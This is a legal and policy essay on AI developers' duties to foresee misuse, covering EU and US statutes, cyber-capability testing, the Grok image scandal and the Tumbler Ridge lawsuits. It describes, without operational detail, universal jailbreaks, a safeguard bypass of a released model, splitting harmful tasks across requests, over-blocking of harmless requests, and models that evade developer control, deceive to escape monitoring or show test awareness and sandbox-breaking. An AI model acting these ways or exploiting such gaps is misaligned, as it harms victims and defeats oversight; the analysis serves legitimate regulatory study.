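The pupil who makes a sexual picture of a classmate does not break this rule, because the Act does not regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes. He may still face punishment under national criminal law. If the company that supplied the generator broke the ban, it can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover or €35 million, far more than for neglecting a systemic risk.

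### Assessing platforms without monitoring everyone

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a similar duty on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission designates them. Under Article 34, such a company must assess how its service could contribute to harms such as the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and damage to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. It must do this every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. The assessment must consider deliberate manipulation of the service as well as the company's own design choices. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.

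These duties do not conflict with Article 8's ban on general monitoring, because a company can study a class of misuse without examining every item users post. Before a social network adds an image editor, for example, its staff can study complaints about similar editors, test whether the new one will undress people in volunteers' photographs, and block such edits, all without looking at users' pictures. The Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026, partly over whether X had assessed the risks of features based on its chatbot, Grok, before adding them.

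These articles apply to an AI developer only if it runs a designated service. The European Parliament and Council have allowed for this by giving the Commission power over AI systems that qualify as very large platforms or search engines, or form part of one.

### Published plans in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten Act copies SB 53's thresholds for developers and definition of catastrophic risk, but covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

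Harm above the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion counts as catastrophic only if it arises from one incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
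- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Only the weapons category clearly covers a person who directs the model to do harm. A hacker who gives an AI agent a target and leaves it to work unsupervised may fall within the second category, but one who supervises each step does not, even if the attack does more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, so it does not cover a model that only repeats a chemistry textbook.

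SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews those safeguards before release, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

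Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards. If one company has outside experts test a model for months and another has two employees test it for a week, both comply if that is what their frameworks promised. A company can weaken its promises if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York's wording makes an empty framework harder to defend, but does not require the framework to be effective.

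Publishing a framework still has some value. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and make it illegal for a company to break its own framework. Rivals, journalists and safety researchers can compare frameworks and criticise weak ones. Both laws leave other legal duties in place, so someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence and use the developer's broken promise as evidence.

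The penalties are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but these penalties do not apply to them. New York's law expressly gives private individuals no right to sue over violations.

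### What became of "reasonable care"

California nearly adopted a stronger rule in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to implement safeguards against critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. This was close to the standard in negligence law, except that the state could have enforced it before anyone was hurt.

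After the veto, the governor convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as the first priorities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put those recommendations into law.

New York's law changed similarly. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also dealt with misuse more directly than any law now in force. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's conduct also had to be a substantial factor in it, and it had to be harm that reasonable precautions could have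 prevented or reduced. The rewritten Act dropped both the prohibition and this test, and provides only that a developer may argue that someone else was responsible.

### Incident reports and what other developers should foresee

When one company's model is misused, the same misuse becomes more foreseeable for other developers. A law that requires incident reports could therefore give every developer a duty to anticipate misuse that was reported to only one of them, provided that the law covers the right incidents and the information reaches the other developers.

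The American laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. On the most natural reading, deliberate misuse of a model that its developer still controls becomes reportable only after a catastrophe. If someone uses a model to plan a biological attack and the police arrest them before they harm anyone, neither law requires the developer to report the misuse.

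New York's original bill would have covered more near misses. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it required reports of events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to its weights.

The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Under this "reason to know" standard, a New York developer cannot gain time by leaving the last step of its investigation unfinished. Both states require developers to inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

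The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader. One death is enough, as is serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Article 55 requires developers to report "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice turns this into deadlines for a first report:

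- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm

If a patient died because a criminal had used an AI agent to lock a hospital's records, a developer that had signed the Code would have to report the death to the AI Office within ten days of learning of its agent's involvement. The deadline would be shorter if the attack had seriously disrupted the hospital. In California and New York, the developer would probably not have to report the death, because one death is far below the threshold and the agent did what its user wanted.

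Sharing incident reports is the weaker part of all these systems. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. The state will publish anonymised, combined information annually from January 2027, and New York will do so from January 2028. Another developer might therefore wait up to a year to learn of an incident, and then get only a vague account. The Code of Practice is better because signatories must consider incidents involving similar models when they look for risks, although they can consider only the incidents they hear about.

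Regulators have good reason not to publish a working method for making a poison, but they could promptly tell developers which class of misuse occurred and which kind of safeguard failed. That would be enough for developers to test their own models. New York's regulator can make rules about sharing information after an incident, so it could require this disclosure without new legislation. California's law lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, but does not mention other developers.

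### Misuse that no developer has to look for

| Law | In force | What the company must assess | What it must then do | First incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | 2 December 2026 | Intimate images without consent; child sexual abuse material | Have adequate safeguards and correct reported misuse | No separate rule |
| AI Act, Article 9 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Foreseeable misuse of high-risk systems | Reduce risk to an acceptable level | 2–15 days |
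| AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Systemic risks | Mitigate them | Without undue delay; 2–15 days under the Code |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | 2023 | Listed harms on the largest platforms | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | Prompt report to police of suspected threats to life |
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Publish a framework and follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk |
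| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | Publish a framework and follow it | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk |

Ordinary fraud is the most common misuse that these laws leave out. A developer whose chatbot writes scam messages impersonating stranded grandchildren does not have to test for this unless it decides that such fraud is a systemic risk or runs a designated platform. The same is true of stalking, as when a man used an AI agent to find his former wife from the shadows in a photograph, and of blackmail that does not involve intimate images. The laws cover hacking only partly, since the Code focuses on large-scale attacks and the American laws focus on attacks that a model carries out unsupervised.

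One EU rule may help with fraud indirectly. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* explains that companies must mark artificial audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. A bank or phone company with the right detector might recognise a cloned voice before a customer sends money, but a father who gets a call in his daughter's cloned voice has no detector. The rule also does not require developers to find out beforehand how easily their models can imitate a real person's voice.

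## How developers anticipate misuse, and where it fails

The AI laws of Europe, California and New York let developers choose their own tests and, within limits, their own safeguards. A duty to anticipate misuse can therefore achieve only as much as developers can discover and prevent. Cyberattacks are a good example because developers test for them in detail and publish many of the results.

### Which attackers to plan for

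Most leading developers state in their safety frameworks which levels of ability would worry them and what they will do if a model reaches one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) calls these levels "high" and "critical", and Google DeepMind calls its own "critical capability levels". Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company complies with SB 53 and the European Code of Practice.

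Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published in September with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known methods of attack but still depends on people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model could run the whole operation alone, invent new methods and adapt to keep its access to the target. A Tier 1 model would mostly make competent criminals faster, while a Tier 2 model could let someone with a grudge and no technical skill attack a hospital just by naming it as the target.

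### What the model adds to an attacker's ability

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards switched off, because they would have hidden what the model can do. In one test, the model received details of 50 kinds of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser. It had to write an exploit, a piece of code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), compared with 221 for its predecessor, Mythos 5, and 131 for the less capable Opus 5. This rate does not show how often the model could break into Firefox users' computers, because the test left out some of the browser's defences and Mozilla had fixed the flaws in the next version.

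Another test covered about 830 entry points in open-source programs. All three models were about equally good at finding flaws, causing at least a crash in roughly four-fifths of their attempts. The new model, Mythos 5.1, was better at turning flaws into attacks. It took control of what the program did next on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5.

The relevant measure for a release decision is how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it. A 98% success rate would not be concerning if a free program did equally well.

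### Whether the result crosses a threshold

Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1. It had seen no new kind of attack from the model, but it thought the model was getting closer to Tier 2 and chose to add extra safeguards. In November it also put Mythos 5.2 in Tier 1. That model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.1 had rediscovered 78.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

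In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind and where the threshold will be next time. He admits he doesn't know how to find the right answer. The tiers describe abilities in words, so someone has to judge whether a set of scores shows those abilities. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Mythos 5.1 produced a complete exploit in 222 of 410 attempts on the ExploitBench benchmark. Two months later, Mowshowitz described the benchmark as essentially saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for it to measure further progress.

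Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a campaign to manipulate public opinion. The model scored within the range associated with Tier 2 for that risk. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people being manipulated were simulated. Both are good reasons to distrust the test, but a threshold offers less protection if the company can discount the result after seeing it. A regulator or jury would want to know whether Anthropic had these doubts beforehand.

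### One model with two kinds of access

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model can give vetted customers fuller access than the public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, which has fewer. Checking customers can distinguish a hospital's security staff from a criminal attacking the hospital, even when both use the same skill and make the same request.

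According to the September system card, Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards used a small detector that monitored the model's internal activity in every conversation and flagged anything related to cybersecurity. A separate AI model then examined the flagged conversations and helped decide which to block. On most of Anthropic's services, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 did, which is true as long as the detector and the reviewing model catch the attackers' requests.

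Anthropic blocks only some hacking-related uses of Fable 5.1. The model will look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, which the program's owner normally has. It will not look for flaws in compiled programs, because people who lack the source code are more often attackers, though Anthropic accepts that some of them have innocent reasons.

This caution burdens honest users. When Fable 5 came out in June, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and the company said it had set them at a level that would catch some harmless requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the burden of the precaution has fallen by more than half with no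 increase in risk, which makes omitting it harder to justify under the Hand formula.

Release decisions can also change quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class. It doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch. In August, it began giving more defenders access to Mythos 5's cybersecurity capabilities through a product that scans customers' own code (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

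### Attacking the safeguards before release

Anthropic tests safeguards by attacking them. It gives another AI model up to 400 calls to get Fable's help with a realistic crime, such as encrypting a victim's files for ransom, and automatically checks whether the crime would have worked. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, also spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. It never obtained a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic found that one was the repair of a flaw, which its policy allows, and that the other ten were made up of requests that its policy allows individually.

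Those ten are the difficult ones, because a safeguard that judges each request separately can work as designed and still miss a task that someone has split across several requests. Fable 5.2's safeguards therefore look for patterns across requests, and Anthropic keeps most customers' data for 30 days to make this possible. So anticipating misuse before release creates work and reduces customers' privacy for as long as the service runs.

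### A bypass in the first week

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared hostile actors would do the same and imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone.

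In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including rivals', could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. By that measure, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing that other models couldn't provide. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

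Anthropic had foreseen this kind of event. It said at launch that making any model completely resistant to such techniques is probably impossible. But nobody could have trained a classifier against the Amazon technique before someone found it, so the fix depended on a report. What the company and the government both lacked was an agreed way to judge how serious a report is. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

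- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it

A notice rule for AI would need something similar. Without it, a developer might have to treat every clever prompt as an emergency, or might dismiss a serious one as trivial.

### How hard safeguards are to break

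A developer may foresee a kind of misuse and still be unable to prevent it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its staff look for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that they found one in every system they tested.

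The time they needed rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, as Computer Weekly reported. A task that takes experts several hours will stop most teenagers but not a foreign intelligence service. The Institute found this improvement only for certain models and certain kinds of request.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading companies' models. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could be broken for far less.

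FAR.AI's result weakens the excuse that everyone's safeguards fail, which a developer accused of carelessness might make by citing the Institute's finding. If two companies can make an attack cost thousands of dollars, a third whose model can be broken for a small fraction of that has to explain why it did not do the same. However, these tests measure only the cost of attacks the testers thought of, and a better attack could lower all of these costs.

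Testing may also become less reliable as models improve. According to Help Net Security, output from the two 5.2 models more often included comments about possibly being in a test than output from Anthropic's other recent models did. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Misuse missing from the list

A developer can also fail to test for a danger it already knows about. In April 2025, soon after OpenAI released its o3 model, users began showing that it could use small visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken. TechCrunch, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI's safety report for the model did not address this. OpenAI replied that it trained its models to refuse requests for private information. OpenAI had already described the danger in a 2023 safety report on GPT-4V, an earlier model that could interpret images.

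The case resembles the example of the man who finds his former wife from the shadows and paving in a picture, except that OpenAI had already identified this class of misuse. The model had since become better at it. A developer can miss such a change if it lists new risks for each model without reviewing the old ones.

Some omissions are deliberate. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies. Developers rarely set thresholds for ordinary misuse like those they set for weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic tests how its models answer requests that touch on its usage policy, and it found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models did. It released the model anyway, after finding that safety instructions added on its own website improved the results. The release may have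 been reasonable, since the differences were modest. Mowshowitz noticed somewhat worse results again in version 5.2 but was not worried, partly because he suspects that the grading is often wrong to fault the model's answers.

### The Grok images

The most widely reported failure of recent years involved a kind of misuse that had been widely anticipated. Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and by 2025 also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok alter photographs that other people had posted, using only a short written instruction. Grok could then post the result publicly. Users had it alter photographs of women and children to undress them, put them in sexual poses and sometimes show them being hurt.

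X had plenty of warning about fake sexual images. In January 2024, such images of the singer Taylor Swift spread so widely on X that the network temporarily blocked searches for her name. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in the spring of 2025. That summer, xAI added a "spicy" mode for sexual material to its image and video generator, and journalists soon reported that it produced topless videos of Swift.

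Estimates of the number of sexualised images vary with the method. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *The New York Times* estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) describes the images of children as "at least" 23,000 pieces of child sexual abuse material. That is more definite than the evidence allows, because the Center found only about 100 such images in its sample and had to judge ages by appearance. The true number could be somewhat higher or lower, but it would still be large after any plausible correction.

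xAI restricted the feature in stages. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation by Grok on X to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service, and people could still use the separate Grok app. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, for subscribers or anyone else. Reuters then found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, as CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* recalls.

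### What the authorities did

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January. Gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots prevented it from investigating images made in the separate Grok app, but it obtained changes there by talking to the company, now called SpaceXAI. The app stopped making images of real people in revealing clothing and later stopped showing or generating pornographic images for users in Britain. Ofcom also found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this. By 14 October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not issued a provisional decision on whether X broke the law.

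The European Commission's investigation of X was still open in early December. The Commission fined X in December 2025, but The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* describes that case as concerning X's advertising database and researchers' access to data, so the fine did not result from the Grok affair.

American states acted quickly at first. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of these images. A week later, 35 attorneys general wrote jointly to the company. Such letters put a company on notice and can precede a lawsuit, but they are not findings that it has broken the law.

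### The complaint about assessment and the complaint about delay

Critics accuse X both of failing to assess the risk and of responding too slowly, and the evidence for each is different.

The complaint about assessment concerns what X did before the feature appeared, so it would be valid even if nobody had misused Grok. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under the Digital Services Act assessed Grok. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a low risk that X had under control. Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each version of Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it in the reports. X might respond that Grok is a separate service. The Commission has not yet decided.

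The complaint about delay is about what X did once the images were appearing. Ofcom has examined how X assessed the risk beforehand, how easily people could report an image, and how X decided what to do about reports. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline did not yet apply. It would have helped individual victims, but 3 million images in 11 days is about 190 a minute, too many for any complaints department to handle. The only adequate response was to change the feature. xAI took about two weeks to make its first change, which limited who could make the images but not what they could show.

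Vergnolle believes that xAI removed Grok's safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, against an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. She also cites a lawsuit alleging that xAI lacked safeguards standard in the industry. The staffing figure is second-hand, the lawsuit's claims are only allegations, and motive is hard to prove from outside. The restriction of 14 January is better evidence, because it suggests that xAI could have blocked at least some of these requests in December, although the images that Reuters obtained afterwards show that the block was far from reliable.

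OpenAI's failure with o3 was mainly one of foresight, because its published assessment left out a danger that had grown. The Fable bypass exposed a small gap in Anthropic's precautions. Anthropic had expected such gaps in general, but could close this one only after it was reported. xAI's failure of foresight was simpler. If it did not assess how Grok would edit strangers' photographs, it missed a risk that was already publicly known. Its failure of precaution did the most damage, because it released an image editor without reliably blocking the most obvious abuse. It then responded slowly and at first addressed the wrong problem. Even if a duty to respond had required xAI to repair the feature as well as delete pictures, that duty would have begun only with the first complaints, after the first victims had already seen publicly posted images that had been edited to undress them.

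## When a developer's own monitoring flags a dangerous user

A developer sometimes learns of a dangerous user before anyone complains, because its own software flags the user's conversations. Once an employee reads them, the company has actual knowledge that few people outside it could have. It can close the account, but that does not stop an armed user from attacking people. It is harder to decide whether the company must also tell the police. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025 over a user in British Columbia, who killed eight people the following February.

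### The bystander's freedom to do nothing

Under the common law, a person who sees a stranger about to step onto thin ice need not call out, even though it would be easy. Someone who overhears a man in a pub planning to attack his neighbour need not warn the neighbour or ring the police. The law generally holds people responsible for dangers they create, but not for ignoring dangers that others create. Judges have been reluctant to force people to help, partly because it is hard to decide which of fifty bystanders should pay damages when nobody does.

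The main exception is a special relationship. In the landlord cases it was between the owner and the victim, but a defendant can also have one with the dangerous person, as a prison does with a violent inmate or a parent does with a small child who throws stones. The prison and the parent have some power over that person, and they have a legal duty to use it with reasonable care.

### Tarasoff and the intended victim

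In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, revealed that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. According to Lior's *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), the clinicians decided he needed to be confined and told the campus police, orally and in writing. The police found him rational, accepted his promise to stay away from her and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar later shot and stabbed her to death.

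Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court held that the clinicians' relationship with Poddar could give them a duty to protect her, even though she was not their patient. A therapist who determines, or under professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, that might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The campus police owed her no duty to warn because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar.

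California then narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender into his mother's custody although he had threatened to kill some child in the neighbourhood. He killed a small boy within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. A 1985 statute limits a therapist's liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. A therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

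The rule remains controversial, but most states have adopted some version of it. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit them to, and four that do neither.

### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company has confirmed that it did so because she had discussed scenarios involving gun violence, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*. It has also said that it considered alerting the police but did not (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026), because it judged that the conversations fell short of the "imminent and credible" risk its policy required.

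According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs in the later lawsuits allege that OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that a safety team reviewed it and recommended sending the conversations to the police, and that the company's leaders vetoed this. Some plaintiffs say Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, has called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

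OpenAI admits that Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which it says it discovered only after the attack. One family alleges that the company made it easy for her to return, because a help page told people with deactivated accounts that they could sign up again "immediately" with a different email address.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils and an educational assistant before shooting herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. The Canadian government demanded safety changes, and the company committed to notifying the authorities about credible threats, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a letter to the town dated 23 April that he was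 "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the closed account.

### The lawsuits so far

Maya Gebala's mother filed the first claim in March, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. The shooter had wounded Maya, a 12-year-old, in the head and neck. In late April, seven sets of plaintiffs, including Gebala's family, sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. Thirty people who had been at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, filed their own complaints there on 2 September. Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, blamed OpenAI for the September suits because it had walked away from mediation.

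British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI in the same court on 21 September. They want the company to pay for the emergency response and a replacement school, and to make ChatGPT safer.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' cases on the grounds that they belong in Canada. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) quotes its argument that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. OpenAI also says the witnesses and records are in Canada. The province has replied that the most important evidence, the shooter's conversations and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (2026)).

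The choice of court could affect the outcome. Judges in British Columbia do not have to follow *Tarasoff*, and damages are likely to be lower there. The province's Apology Act also prevents courts from using an apology as evidence of fault, so Altman's letter would probably be of little use to the plaintiffs.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations secret. She allowed redactions of "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The plaintiffs' largely unredacted complaints are due to become public on 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Her order does not decide whether the cases stay in California or whether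 OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

### Knowledge of one user, or a dangerous design

The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of ignoring what it knew about this user and of designing a chatbot that would foreseeably be dangerous when used by someone like her. They have made both accusations from the start. The March claim, as quoted in CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*, alleges that the company had "specific knowledge" of her plans and that ChatGPT's design risked making users psychologically dependent on it.

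The claim about knowledge depends on the flagged conversations and OpenAI's internal records. The plaintiffs must show what the shooter wrote, what the reviewers concluded and why the company overruled them, if it did. They do not have to prove any fault in the chatbot. But because the claim is about a failure to act, they need an exception to the rule that bystanders generally have no duty to intervene. Gebala's lawyers rely on *Tarasoff*, arguing that ChatGPT in effect practised psychology without a licence and that OpenAI therefore entered into a special relationship with some of its users, including the shooter.

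They must also prove that a report would have made a difference. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the province says "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the shooting. That is possible, but nobody knows what officers would have done in June 2025 about a teenager who had described violence to a chatbot, or whether their response would still have mattered eight months later. In *Tarasoff*, the clinicians did call the police, who talked to Poddar and released him.

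The design claim doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to have read her messages, so it can cover the second account, which the company says it did not know about. It also doesn't require a special relationship, because supplying a chatbot is an act rather than a failure to act. The plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI should have expected people to plan violence with ChatGPT, that a reasonable alternative design was available, and that the chatbot's answers contributed to the attack.

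Foreseeability may be the easiest of these to prove. Gebala's lawyers cite three attacks before June 2025 in which the attacker had allegedly used ChatGPT: a bombing in Las Vegas, a stabbing at a Finnish school and a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has acknowledged that it identified an account linked to the Florida gunman soon after the April 2025 shooting, and says it passed information to the police.

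The evidence about the design is more mixed. British Columbia criticises the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, for telling ChatGPT to "assume best intentions". It adds that OpenAI introduced a "red line" against violence only in December 2025. That was still two months before the shooting. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* points out that the guidelines also require the model to refuse when a user signals a criminal purpose, and that OpenAI says its models do not fully follow them. ChatGPT's actual responses to her matter much more than the guidelines, and Judge Corley called them "a central issue" in the cases.

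One claim can be weak without weakening the other. If the flagged conversations were vague, the company had less reason to call the police, but the second account might still show that ChatGPT encouraged her. If ChatGPT refused to help and tried to calm her down, the design claim would be weak, but the reviewers' alleged recommendation would be just as damaging to the company.

The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting. That claim looks harder to prove after *Taamneh*, where the platforms' inaction did not count as assistance. Tailored advice on carrying out an attack would be closer to assistance than inaction is, but the plaintiffs would still have to show that the company itself had a guilty state of mind.

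### How far a developer resembles a therapist

A therapist takes on a particular patient, examines them and usually sees them again, whereas OpenAI accepts anyone with an email address. Gebala's lawyers can point to Altman's remark on a podcast in July 2025 that people, especially young ones, use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". The remark shows that OpenAI knew about the practice, but the company still lacks a clinician's training and power to have someone detained. The argument that OpenAI has control is somewhat stronger, since it can change how the model responds to a user and close the account. Even so, OpenAI's power is over a tool the person uses, unlike the power a prison or psychiatric ward has over the person.

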